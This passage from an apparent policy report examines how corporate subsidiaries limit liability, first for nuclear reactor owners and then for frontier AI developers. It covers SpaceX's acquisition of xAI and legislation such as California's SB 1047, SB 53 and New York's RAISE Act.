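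New York's regulator rejected Entergy's spin-off plan in March 2010 as contrary to the public interest, according to World Nuclear News' *New York commission rejects Entergy spin-off plan* (2010). Riverkeeper's *PSC rejects plan to spin off Indian Point reactors* says the regulator's staff had cited Enexus's poor credit rating and $3.5 billion of debt. Riverkeeper had opposed the plan, but VermontBiz's *Vermont Yankee owner Entergy pulls plug on spinoff Enexus* also says the decision was based on the debt, which it puts at about $3 billion. New York officials were also concerned about a leak of radioactive tritium at Vermont Yankee. Power Magazine reported that Entergy soon withdrew the plan. Vermont's board still ruled against it in June, partly to guide any later proposal.

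Five of the six reactors had closed by the end of 2022, though not all for financial reasons. Enexus would have had to repay its lenders while losing most of its income and starting to decommission its plants. The cap on accident liability would not have reduced its debt or its decommissioning costs.

### The bankruptcy of FirstEnergy Solutions

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility group, separated its four reactors from its main business. Its utilities still owned the reactors in 2004, but the group later moved them into companies under FirstEnergy Solutions, a subsidiary that sold power on the open market. After years of low electricity prices, FirstEnergy Solutions filed for bankruptcy in March 2018, but its parent did not.

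FirstEnergy paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle claims by the subsidiary and its creditors, but it kept its regulated utilities out of the bankruptcy. The reactors continued to run, and the subsidiary became an independent company called Energy Harbor in 2020.

Low electricity prices have often hurt reactor owners. Seven of the 13 American reactors that closed permanently between 2013 and 2022 could not compete in their regional wholesale markets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). An owner that expects such losses has a reason to put a reactor in a separate company even if it never expects an accident.

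The FirstEnergy case is little evidence of whether a bankrupt owner would pay for an accident, because no accident occurred. Schlissel and colleagues report that courts in several earlier bankruptcies had allowed reactor owners to keep paying for safety and decommissioning. Those owners all had other assets, and FirstEnergy Solutions also had coal-fired power stations, so none of these bankruptcies tested a company whose only asset was a reactor.

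### Why owners set up separate companies

Electricity deregulation explains much of the timing of these transfers. During the 1990s, states began to separate power generation from the local networks that deliver electricity, and some required or encouraged utilities to transfer their power stations. In GAO's list, every dated transfer of a reactor to an LLC was between November 1999 and November 2002. The liability cap had existed since 1957, so it cannot explain why owners reorganized then.

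Congress did change the Act before the reorganizations, raising the second-layer payment in 1988 from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. This gave owners a larger payment to avoid, but it applied to every large reactor, and owners did not treat all their reactors alike. Florida Power & Light kept four reactors in its Florida utility, while its parent used an LLC for Seabrook in New Hampshire. Dominion's Virginia utility owned four reactors directly, while a separate chain of companies owned Millstone. Entergy also used separate companies for the northern reactors it had bought to sell power on the open market.

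These comparisons suggest that the market a reactor served mattered more than its accident liability, which was much the same in regulated and deregulated markets. Owners may still have wanted protection from other losses. Regulated utilities could normally charge customers for the cost of running and decommissioning a reactor, whereas an owner selling at market prices had to bear any shortfall. Deregulation therefore gave companies a practical reason to separate their reactors and increased the losses that a separate company could keep from reaching its parent.

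Tax helps to explain why many owners chose LLCs. A 1988 ruling by the tax authorities allowed an LLC to be taxed like a partnership, with its profits passing through to its owners. But a group can get this benefit by putting all its reactors in one LLC, as Exelon largely did, so tax does not explain why other groups used a separate company for each plant.

Finance and acquisitions better explain the single-plant companies. Entergy bought its northern reactors one or two at a time. A separate owner makes it easier to borrow against a plant or sell it later. Entergy said its holding companies let it separate different kinds of financing and investment and "better manage and control risks," which could refer to ordinary commercial risks as well as accidents. Industry representatives quoted in *Reactor Sales Are Said to Endanger Accident Payments* denied that the new ownership threatened the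 insurance system and said specialist owners had safety benefits.

### Would owners have divided more without a cap?

The cap might have prevented a good deal of division, though not all of it, because without it owners might have put every reactor in its own company. This cannot be tested against the American record, because the cap has covered commercial reactors since the industry began.

The industry's early history suggests that companies did not consider a subsidiary an adequate substitute for a cap. Limited liability was already available in the 1950s, yet companies still treated the risk of a huge accident claim as an obstacle to building reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service, the industry still describes the cap as a prerequisite for new reactors, even though LLCs are now common. A subsidiary leaves some risk that a court will pierce the corporate veil and hold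 the parent liable, and it does not protect a company that wants to own its reactors directly. The cap also benefits suppliers of reactor equipment, who may not own a plant. However, an industry has reason to defend a cap even if it could manage without one.

New small reactors could provide a better test. Owners of reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts owe nothing towards the second layer. Under current rules, they need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays for any further harm to the public up to a total of $560 million. A separate company would therefore save the parent almost nothing on accident claims. If owners of small reactors still set up a company for each plant, they probably do so for tax or financing reasons, or to limit losses that the cap does not cover.

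## Frontier AI: SpaceX and xAI, and what a separate training or deployment company would need

Tax and debt also feature in the clearest case from frontier AI, SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026. Both were Elon Musk's companies. SpaceX made rockets and satellites, while xAI made the Grok chatbot and owned the social media platform X. SpaceX kept xAI as a subsidiary, so people with claims against xAI could not automatically collect from SpaceX. The reported reasons for this structure were tax, xAI's debts and its existing legal disputes, not protection from a catastrophic AI accident.

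### How SpaceX bought xAI

When one company merges directly into another, the surviving company takes on the debts and lawsuits of both. In a triangular merger, the buyer avoids this by having a subsidiary merge with the target. According to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the deal, SpaceX used a two-step triangular merger with two intermediary companies in Nevada.

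The deal was private, but TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* sets out the likely steps, based on Nevada filings and press reports:

1. SpaceX created a temporary subsidiary, which merged into xAI's holding company. The holding company's shareholders received SpaceX shares.
2. The holding company then merged into a new LLC that SpaceX owned. The LLC took over its property, which may have been just its shares in the companies that ran xAI and X.

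This let xAI's shareholders put off paying tax on their SpaceX shares until they sold them. Some simpler structures would have put that deferral at risk, because xAI had reportedly paid some employees cash for their shares. One such structure requires the buyer to pay entirely in voting shares, while the two-step version allows up to 60% of the price to be cash. But tax law can treat the two steps as a single direct merger into the buyer, so a direct merger into SpaceX could presumably have had the same tax treatment. Tax alone therefore does not explain why SpaceX kept a separate company.

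The structure also prevented xAI's lenders from demanding early repayment on the grounds that the company had changed hands. xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt from X and had since borrowed at least $5 billion more. This advantage may have been small. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Reuters that the loan terms would presumably have treated SpaceX as an affiliate of Musk, so even a direct merger would not have triggered repayment. The advantage was also brief. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that by early March, lenders were hearing that X and xAI would repay all of their roughly $17.5 billion of debt.

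The third benefit was protection from xAI's legal liabilities. European authorities were investigating X over accusations that Grok had spread sexualized fake images of real women and children. Reuters reported that keeping xAI separate would help insulate SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, called such insulation "a key reason" to buy a business through a subsidiary, though he was describing acquisitions in general. Neither SpaceX nor xAI commented.

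SpaceX plausibly wanted protection from these disputes, but the merger's structure is weak evidence of how it regarded larger risks. Buyers in many industries use triangular mergers, even when the target could never cause a disaster. The deal also preserved an existing separation. People with claims against xAI could not collect from SpaceX before the merger, so they lost nothing when SpaceX kept the companies apart. Kerr-McGee's creditors, by contrast, lost access to an oil business that had been available to pay them.

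Some of xAI's creditors gained from the merger. xAI's bonds rose from 107 to 113.5 cents on the dollar because investors expected to benefit from SpaceX's stronger finances. In March, SpaceX borrowed $20 billion and used it to repay the debts of both X and xAI. A parent may voluntarily repay its subsidiary's lenders to lower the group's interest costs, but it has much less reason to pay for an accident that costs more than the subsidiary is worth.

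### Is xAI still a separate company?

On May 6, Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and would become "the AI products from SpaceX" (Ashraf, 2026, *SpaceXAI Takes Off*). If SpaceX had legally dissolved xAI and run Grok itself, people Grok later harmed could have brought claims directly against SpaceX. SpaceX would also have taken on xAI's existing liabilities if it had merged with xAI.

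So far, Musk's statement describes the brand better than the legal structure. In April, xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) named X.AI LLC, a Nevada company, as the other party to the contract. Six days after Musk's post, xAI's business *Terms of Service* (2026) still named X.AI LLC. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a June version of its share prospectus, lists X.AI LLC as a subsidiary.

The business then changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July (Moon 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). After President Trump called for people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI (Chu 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Since October 27, customers have contracted with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. This is another Nevada company, or possibly X.AI LLC under a new name. Either way, Grok's users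 still contract with a company separate from SpaceX.

SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that xAI faced regulatory risk under the EU's AI Act and new laws in California and New York, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It also warned that investigations into Grok's sexualized images could lead to lawsuits, liability and the loss of access to some markets. The Jerusalem Post, which carried a Reuters story about the warning, noted that it was unclear whether regulators could exclude SpaceX as a whole or only xAI. SpaceX did not tell investors that its legal separation from xAI would protect them from these problems. But its warnings are weak evidence about the strength of that separation, because companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, and a loss at xAI would hurt SpaceX's shareholders however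 strong the separation is.

X.AI LLC, X Corp. and a third subsidiary each guaranteed the whole of SpaceX's $20 billion loan. The lenders could therefore claim against X.AI LLC despite the corporate separation, but someone with an accident claim against X.AI LLC would need a further legal ground to claim against SpaceX.

Suppose X.AI LLC had $10 billion in assets and caused an accident that did $10 billion of harm. With no other claims against it, it could have paid the victims in full. If SpaceX had also defaulted on its $20 billion loan, the lenders and victims would have had claims of $30 billion against the same $10 billion. The loan was unsecured, so they would have shared the money in proportion to their claims, and the victims would have received about $3.3 billion.

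The guarantee was probably temporary, because SpaceX had to repay the loan from the proceeds of its share sale within six months of receiving them. The guarantee would also be hard to attack as a fraudulent transfer, since the loan had paid off X's and xAI's own debts. But it is the kind of guarantee that Hansmann and Squire thought should make courts more willing to disregard the divisions within a group.

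xAI is unlikely to be thinly capitalized for ordinary lawsuits. The merger valued it at $250 billion, and SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, spent $20.5 billion on capital investments between January 2025 and March 2026. SpaceX stated in the prospectus that "we own and operate" the Colossus data centres, where it trains its models. But SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines "we" as SpaceX and all its consolidated subsidiaries, so the quoted phrase does not identify which company in the group owns the chips. White had the same difficulty with consolidated accounts.

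### Which parts of a developer could own little?

xAI came into SpaceX as a whole business. A group that wanted more protection could instead divide a developer by function, so that the company most likely to cause an accident owned as little as possible.

| Function | What the company needs | Could it own little? |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | Researchers, data and computing power | Yes, if it rents the chips and another company owns the finished model |
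| Owning the model | The model's weights | Not while the weights are valuable |
| Owning the chips | Data centres | Only if lenders have claims on most of their value |
| Testing and internal use | Access to the model and computing power | Yes |
| Selling access | A licence, computing power and customers | Yes, if it passes on most of its revenue |

#### Training

A company can spend enough to train a frontier model without ever owning much. Suppose a parent sends its training subsidiary $1 billion at the start of each month, and the subsidiary spends it on salaries and rented chips. The subsidiary spends $12 billion a year but never has more than about $1 billion. If its contract gives the finished model to an affiliate, it also doesn't own the most valuable thing it makes.

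Renting enough computing power for a single large training run may also cost less than people assume. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI apply once a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

A training company could reach the legal threshold of 10^26 operations by renting chips, without owning a data centre. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. A cluster of 220,000 such chips could finish it in about 13 days.

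Developers pay for researchers, experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. SpaceX's AI business spent $5.1 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024, and chips and cloud computing accounted for most of the increase. A small independent company would struggle to raise that much, but a subsidiary could receive it from its parent in instalments.

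#### Owning the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A company that owns the weights of a leading model has a very valuable asset, so it is not thinly capitalized in the ordinary sense. Its owners also have a lot to lose, including the profits they expect from the model.

Victims might collect much less than the owners lose. Suppose the weights are worth $20 billion and the model causes a $50 billion accident. Afterwards, few customers want the model, regulators restrict its use, and a buyer offers $2 billion for the weights. The owners have lost $20 billion, and the prospect of that loss gave them a strong reason to be careful, but the victims get only $2 billion. Weights can also lose value quickly without any accident, because developers keep releasing better models.

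A company that only licenses the weights may run a model worth billions and still have almost nothing its creditors could sell, because they generally cannot transfer a non-exclusive licence without the owner's consent. After an accident, the owner could end the licence and license the model to another affiliate, if people were still willing to use it. Victims would need a claim against the company that owned the weights to reach them, for instance because it had designed the model carelessly.

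#### Owning or leasing the chips

Chips are easier to value and sell than weights, so they are a more dependable source of money for victims. A developer can keep chips out of their reach by renting them from a separate chip-leasing company, or by selling chips it already owns to investors and renting them back. Victims could still collect from the cash from the sale, as Schwarcz noted of such sales, but a developer that spends quickly on more training might have little left after a few months.

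SpaceX has raised money in a similar way. The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* reports that the prospectus listed another $9 billion of financing, which included "failed sale-leaseback transactions" involving AI equipment. In accounting, "failed" means that the deal is treated as a loan and the equipment stays on the seller's books, usually because the seller has kept too much control over it. A company's accounts can therefore include chips that would do little to compensate its victims, if the financier holds legal title to them or a secured claim on them.

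Leasing chips makes commercial sense because it spreads their cost over time. Developers also rent from competitors when they need more capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's creditors could not seize those chips, but Anthropic has valuable models and customers, so this was not an attempt to become judgment-proof. The deal suggests that a training company with few assets and only rented chips would not look unusual.

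The chip owner would have plenty of assets but might not be liable, because a company that only supplies computing power has less control over a model's behaviour than the company that trains or runs it. Separating the two therefore leaves the assets in the company that victims are less likely to sue successfully.

#### Testing and internal use

A model with internet access could damage other people's websites or computers while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. A group might miss this important source of risk if it expected most accidents to happen after sales began and so set up a company with few assets only to sell the model.

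If the parent company runs the tests, claims for such damage would be against it. To avoid this, the group would have to put testing and internal use in a company with few assets too. This would be possible because that company could rent chips and hold only a temporary licence to the model.

It would also have less reason to contain the damage if a test went wrong, as Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's lifeboat argument implies. A testing company with $50 million might pay for a precaution that made an accident less likely. But it would have no financial reason to pay for one that only reduced the harm from $5 billion to $500 million, such as a system for quickly cutting off a model that has reached outside computers, because either amount would bankrupt it.

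#### Selling access

The company that sells access receives the customers' money but can pass most of it to its affiliates. If it earns $10 billion a year and pays them $9.8 billion to license the model and rent chips, it has $200 million left for salaries and claims. Creditors would find these payments harder to undo than dividends, because the company receives something of value in return. They could challenge the payments if the affiliates charged far more than the licence and chips were worth, but a fair price is hard to establish for a model that no independent company can license.

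OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Deployment Company, but a deployment company can help customers install and adapt a model without running it. If OpenAI continued to run the model, OpenAI could still face claims over how the model behaved. The Deployment Company would mainly face claims over its own work, such as giving a model access to a customer's payment system without proper safeguards.

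### Who directs the work

A parent company would find it hard to stay out of the decisions that determine whether a model is safe. Under the Bestfoods test for polluted sites, a parent can be liable if it manages the hazardous work itself. Ordinary accident law also holds companies responsible for what their employees do. At a frontier developer, senior researchers decide how to train a model, whether it may use the internet during a test, and when it is ready for release. If the parent employs those researchers, it may be liable for their mistakes even if a subsidiary signs the contracts and rents the chips.

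The parent could move the researchers to the subsidiary and let them make these decisions, but it would then give up control over a product the whole group might depend on. An oil company can let a subsidiary run one tanker without much effect on the rest of its business, but a developer may have only one leading model.

SpaceX's plans show how much a company may gain from keeping the functions together. Its prospectus described its AI business as "highly vertically integrated" and credited its fast progress partly to owning its training infrastructure. SpaceX also combines Grok with data from X. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and controls the election of its directors. If he made a safety decision about Grok, a court might have to decide whether he was acting for SpaceX or for the subsidiary. Holding posts at both companies would not by itself make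 SpaceX liable.

SpaceX has also put its own name on the AI company, whereas Exxon took its name off its tanker business after the Valdez spill. A shared name does not make a parent liable for its subsidiary's debts, but it means an accident involving Grok would damage SpaceX's reputation. A parent trying to distance itself from a dangerous business would be unlikely to give that business its name.

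### The parent's own negligence

If a parent trains a model carelessly and licenses it to a sales company with few assets, victims can sue the parent for its own negligence. The division protects the parent only to the extent that the sales company made the careless decisions.

The value of dividing a company depends on how much of the work the parent gives up. If a sales company with $200 million caused $50 billion of harm, it would leave $49.8 billion unpaid.

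- If the parent trained the model, it might have a 60% chance of being liable for the rest. Its expected bill after the accident is about $30 billion.
- If a second thin company trained the model with its own staff, the chance might be only 10%. The parent's expected bill falls to about $5 billion.

These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show why separating sales alone might achieve little. As in Brooks's example of an oil company and its contractor, larger claims would encourage a parent to keep the work under its own control only if it would probably have to pay them anyway.

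Victims would still have to prove that the parent was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. This could be difficult if the model behaved in a way nobody had predicted, or if a customer had changed it. A parent that could show it had taken proper care would have a defence even without a subsidiary, so under a negligence rule a separate company is most useful to a parent that expects to be careless, or fears that a court will wrongly find that it was.

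### Paying for a thin company

Frontier AI needs so much money that a company with few assets may seem unable to compete. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million, and spent $7.7 billion on capital investments. In the next quarter, SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on capital investments across all its businesses, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

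xAI and X paid interest rates as high as 12.5% when they borrowed without SpaceX, while the effective rate on SpaceX's loan was 4.58%. Refinancing roughly halved the combined interest bill, to about $900 million a year. Only part of the difference was due to SpaceX's support, because the new loan also had a different length and came at a different time. Still, a saving this large could easily outweigh what a group would gain by protecting itself from an unlikely accident. If a $100 billion accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $100 million a year.

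But the group can borrow cheaply and still keep its companies separate. SpaceX borrowed in its own name and used the money to pay its subsidiaries' debts, and X.AI LLC remained a separate company. A parent could likewise borrow cheaply, buy chips through one subsidiary and rent them to another that trained models. The training company would have the computing power it needed, and victims of its accidents would have no claim on the chips or on the parent.

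SpaceX's loan agreement barred it from transferring its satellite internet service, Starlink, or other important businesses out of the group, so a Kerr-McGee-style spin-off of the AI business might have needed the lenders' consent. The restriction would not stop SpaceX moving assets between subsidiaries. Such moves would matter little to lenders with claims against the main companies, but could matter a great deal to accident victims.

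An independent contractor would find it harder to raise capital than a subsidiary would, because it has no wealthy parent to fund it. An AI equivalent of Life Sciences, the small company that made Kepone for Allied Chemical, would have to persuade investors to pay for computing power or ask its customer to pay in advance. If one large developer supplied the money, the chips and the instructions, a court would have more reason to conclude that the developer controlled the work.

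### What customers ask for

A bank or hospital that depends on a model might refuse to buy it from a sales company with few assets of its own. It could ask the parent company to guarantee continued service and cover any losses the model causes. Such demands would make the sales company less useful for limiting the parent's liability.

Many customers appear to accept much less under Grok's standard contracts. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses usually limits each side's total liability to the fees from the previous 12 months. A customer that pays $1 million a year could recover only about $1 million for an error that cost it $20 million. Exceptions include gross negligence, fraud and breaches of confidentiality. SpaceXSI promises to cover claims by outsiders only if they allege that the service infringes intellectual property. The limits also protect its affiliates, so piercing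 the corporate veil would not necessarily help a customer recover more.

Large customers may negotiate better terms, and customers may accept the limits partly because they trust SpaceX to support its subsidiary. But the contracts show that a developer can limit much of what it owes to customers without leaving any company thinly capitalized. Customers can compare these limits with competitors' terms before they sign.

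Individual users get even less protection. Grok can browse the web, send messages and deal with financial institutions on a user's behalf. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) make the user responsible for these actions, and SpaceXSI "disclaims all liability" for them as far as the law allows. Users also promise to cover claims against SpaceXSI and its parent companies that arise from their use of the service. That promise would be worth little after a large accident, because hardly any user could pay.

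These contracts don't bind anyone who hasn't signed them. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's computers while carrying out a task for someone else, the hospital would not have agreed to any limit on liability and could sue whichever company it thought responsible. But it would also have had no chance to demand a guarantee from the parent company. Even if the parent had guaranteed all of its subsidiary's contracts, the hospital might be able to collect only from the subsidiary's assets.

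## California's SB 1047 and other ways to reach past the subsidiary

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which would have let the state collect from a frontier developer's parent and sister companies in some circumstances. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care that their most powerful models did not cause disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so no court ever applied its rule on affiliates.

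### What the affiliate clause required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Its rules were meant mainly to prevent mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If a developer broke the rules, the state's Attorney General could sue for damages, a civil penalty and a court order.

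Section 22606(c) dealt with developers that had divided themselves. Courts had to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliates jointly and severally liable, which means that the state could collect the whole amount from any of them, if two things were true:

- In developing their corporate structure, the affiliates had taken steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability."
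- As a result of those steps, the structure would frustrate recovery of penalties, damages or a court order.

This went further than ordinary veil piercing, because a parent with perfect records and separate accounts might still have had to pay. The state could also have collected from a sister company that owned the chips or the model's weights, whereas veil piercing usually makes only a company's owners liable.

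The clause mattered most for damages, because the bill capped penalties but not damages. The cap for a first violation that caused harm was 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, rising to 30% for later violations. For a $140 million training run, that is $14 million or $42 million, which even a thinly capitalized company might be able to pay.

It could also have mattered for court orders. Suppose a judge orders a training company to shut down a dangerous model, but an affiliate holds the weights and runs the model on its own computers. An order against the training company alone might achieve nothing.

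The clause applied only to what the Attorney General could recover under the bill. A hospital suing for its own losses would still have needed to pierce the corporate veil in the ordinary way. The bill sent penalties to a state enforcement fund, but its section on remedies did not specify how damages would reach the people harmed.

The clause also bound courts only "to the maximum extent allowed by law," which left room for argument. Courts often decide whether owners must pay a company's debts under the law of the state where the company was formed. The company that contracts with Grok's users, for example, is a Nevada LLC.

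A neighbouring provision would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to its products. A developer could not have used a promise like the one in Grok's consumer terms to make users pay for the developer's violations.

### Three hypothetical developers

Suppose three companies each have $100 million and no insurance, and each has a much wealthier company behind it. Each trains a model carelessly and causes $1 billion of harm. The table shows how the clause would probably have applied.

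| Developer | Deliberate and unreasonable steps to limit liability? | Would the wealthy company pay under the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary that the parent bought in 2015 | Probably not | No |
| Training company that the parent set up to hold the risk | Yes, if the state can prove the purpose | Yes |
| Independent contractor working for a large customer | Not relevant, because the two are not affiliates | No |

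#### The long-standing subsidiary

The parent bought this laboratory years before anyone trained a frontier model, and kept it separate for ordinary commercial reasons. Victims are still short by $900 million, but the second condition requires the shortfall to result from deliberate steps to limit liability, and the parent took none. It therefore would not pay, although it had as little financial reason to prevent the accident as a parent that had planned the arrangement.

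The answer could change if the parent had recently moved the laboratory's weights to another affiliate, because the state could argue that the transfer was a new step. The outcome is less clear if the parent had kept the laboratory's funding unchanged while its models became more dangerous. That is a choice to keep the laboratory thinly capitalized, but a court might not count it as taking steps.

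#### The thin training company

This parent sends its training company money each month, has it rent chips from one affiliate, and gives the finished weights to another. The clause fits this case best, but the state would have to prove why the parent chose the structure. Kerr-McGee left unusually good evidence of its intentions, but a better-advised parent would record tax, borrowing and management reasons for the structure. SB 1047 also did not specify whether limiting liability had to be the main purpose.

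The bill also did not define "unreasonably." Every subsidiary limits its owner's liability, so the word presumably protected ordinary subsidiaries. A court might have compared the subsidiary's money and insurance with the harm it could cause. In that case, a parent could have avoided the clause by funding or insuring the subsidiary adequately, which would also have protected victims.

Even an uncertain clause could have made the parent more careful. Take the earlier precaution that costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. SB 1047 required reasonable care, so assume that a company that takes the precaution owes nothing. Let *r* be the chance that, after an accident, the parent has to pay the $900 million its subsidiary cannot. Without the precaution, the group expects to lose

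*2% × ($100 million + r × $900 million) = $2 million + r × $18 million.*

This is more than the $5 million cost of the precaution if *r* is above one in six, so the parent would have had a reason to buy it even if the state usually failed to reach the parent's money. However, *r* has to account for everything that might keep the state from reaching that money, including a decision by the Attorney General not to sue.

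#### The independent contractor

The contractor and its customer have no owner in common, so the clause would not have applied to the customer. But SB 1047 placed its duties on the "person" that trained the model, and it defined "person" to include a group "acting in concert." If the customer supplied the chips, the money and some of the engineers, the state might have argued that the two companies had trained the model together and that both were developers.

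That argument would be weak against a customer that only bought the finished model. But if the customer then trained the model further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, it would have become a developer itself.

A rule that covers only affiliates gives a wealthy company some reason to use contractors instead of subsidiaries, although few contractors could afford to train a frontier model.

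### What survived in California and New York

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, contained an almost word-for-word copy of the clause when Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025. The clause had much less money to protect in New York, because the state's Attorney General could seek penalties and court orders but not damages.

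Legislators revised the bill on May 16 and June 9, according to Plural Policy's bill history, and the New York State Legislature's June version no longer contained the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to replace its main thresholds and lower its penalties (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

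California had meanwhile enacted a milder successor to SB 1047, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. Both states now require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers to report serious incidents. Neither law makes a developer's affiliates liable for what the developer does.

An affiliate clause would add little to New York's law or SB 53, because neither provides for damages. The New York State Legislature's final text sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which almost any company that can train a frontier model could afford. It also gives private individuals no new right to sue. SB 53 likewise relies on civil penalties. Accident victims must use ordinary liability law, under which a subsidiary protects its parent as much as it did before.

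#### How the laws count affiliates

Both laws do look beyond a single company when deciding which developers face the stricter duties. They define a company's affiliates as anyone who controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, whether directly or through any number of intermediaries. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

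A training subsidiary that earns nothing is therefore a large developer if its parent earns $10 billion. The parent cannot avoid the stricter rules by keeping revenue out of the subsidiary. But the duties fall on the developer, so the subsidiary owes any penalty.

The rule for computing power is different. Suppose one affiliate trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a second continues the training with another 6 × 10^25. The model passes the 10^26 threshold because both laws count later modifications as well as the original training. But they define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, and neither affiliate has done so alone.

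New York's law would probably still cover the pair, because its definition of a person includes a group acting in concert. SB 53's own definitions include no such rule. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they cannot stay below a threshold by dividing the work.

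In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large AI companies instead of particular models, perhaps according to their annual spending on research and development. A group could also divide this spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, so such a law would need to add it together, as the two states do with revenue.

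New York's June 2025 text had a more serious gap. If a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the new owner took over the legal duties. A parent could have trained a model and then handed both the model and the duties to an affiliate with few assets. The final law dropped this rule.

The final law also requires each large developer to tell a new state office who owns it. A developer with a privately held parent must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including those who held one in the previous five years. It must file again every two years and whenever ownership of a model changes. These filings would help investigators notice that a group had moved a model from one company to another. The law does not require developers to disclose how much money they have, although the office could add that requirement.

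### Liability that does not depend on motive

The hardest part of SB 1047's test was proving why a group chose its structure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has since proposed a model bill in which motive is not a factor. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which any state could adopt, would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage.

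The bill treats a developer's affiliate as a developer too if the connection between them involves "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. The parent of either the long-standing laboratory or the thin training company would therefore have to pay if it ran the subsidiary's work, whatever its reasons for keeping the subsidiary separate.

A parent that left these decisions to its subsidiary might escape liability, which gives parents a reason not to supervise, as the old actual-control test for polluted sites did. The bill also exempts passive investors, lenders and licensors. A group might therefore be able to keep its weights in an affiliate that licensed them out and took no part in running the model.

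The bill covers companies that "conducted or directed" a large training run, so an independent contractor's customer could be liable if it had directed the training and controlled the model. A customer that merely used the model would be exempt. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), goes further and would make even unaffiliated distributors and users of a defective model jointly liable if their own conduct helped cause the harm.

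### Making shareholders pay in proportion

Under Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 proposal, if a company could not pay accident victims in full, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings. This rule would require no test of motive or control.

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion causes $30 billion of harm. Victims would take everything the company has, and the shareholders would owe the other $20 billion. Someone who had $1,000 of shares would lose them and owe another $2,000. A founder with 10% of the company would owe $2 billion. If the founder could not pay, the other shareholders would not have to cover the shortfall, so investors would not need to check how rich the other owners were before buying shares.

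A parent that owns all of a subsidiary would owe all of the subsidiary's unpaid damages, whether the subsidiary is the laboratory from 2015 or the company set up to hold the risk. The parent would then have the same reason to prevent accidents as if it did the work itself. The contractor's shareholders would pay for its accidents, and its customer would pay only if it also owned shares in the contractor.

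The main objection is that, as Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledged, a parent might sell a dangerous subsidiary to someone who owned little else. If the buyer had $5 million of other property, victims could collect only the subsidiary's assets and that $5 million. The sale might also leave the business with worse managers or break up an industry that works better in larger companies.

They replied that an owner with any other property still has more to lose than under limited liability. They saw no reason to assume that the harm from such evasion would outweigh the benefit of making other owners more careful. The reply seems stronger for frontier AI than for taxis, because a poor owner cannot easily fund a business that spends billions of dollars every few months.

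But under the proposal, lenders would owe accident victims nothing, so investors who feared a catastrophe could lend to a developer instead of buying its shares. An owner with little money could then control a company funded by lenders. To prevent this, a legislature would have to decide when a loan gives an investor a large enough share of the profit or control to count as ownership.

Another objection is that the rule would drive out small companies whose owners could not bear the risk. Hansmann and Kraakman considered this an advantage when a company survived only because its victims were subsidizing it. They expected most other small companies to buy more insurance, which would also spread the cost among shareholders in proportion to their investments.

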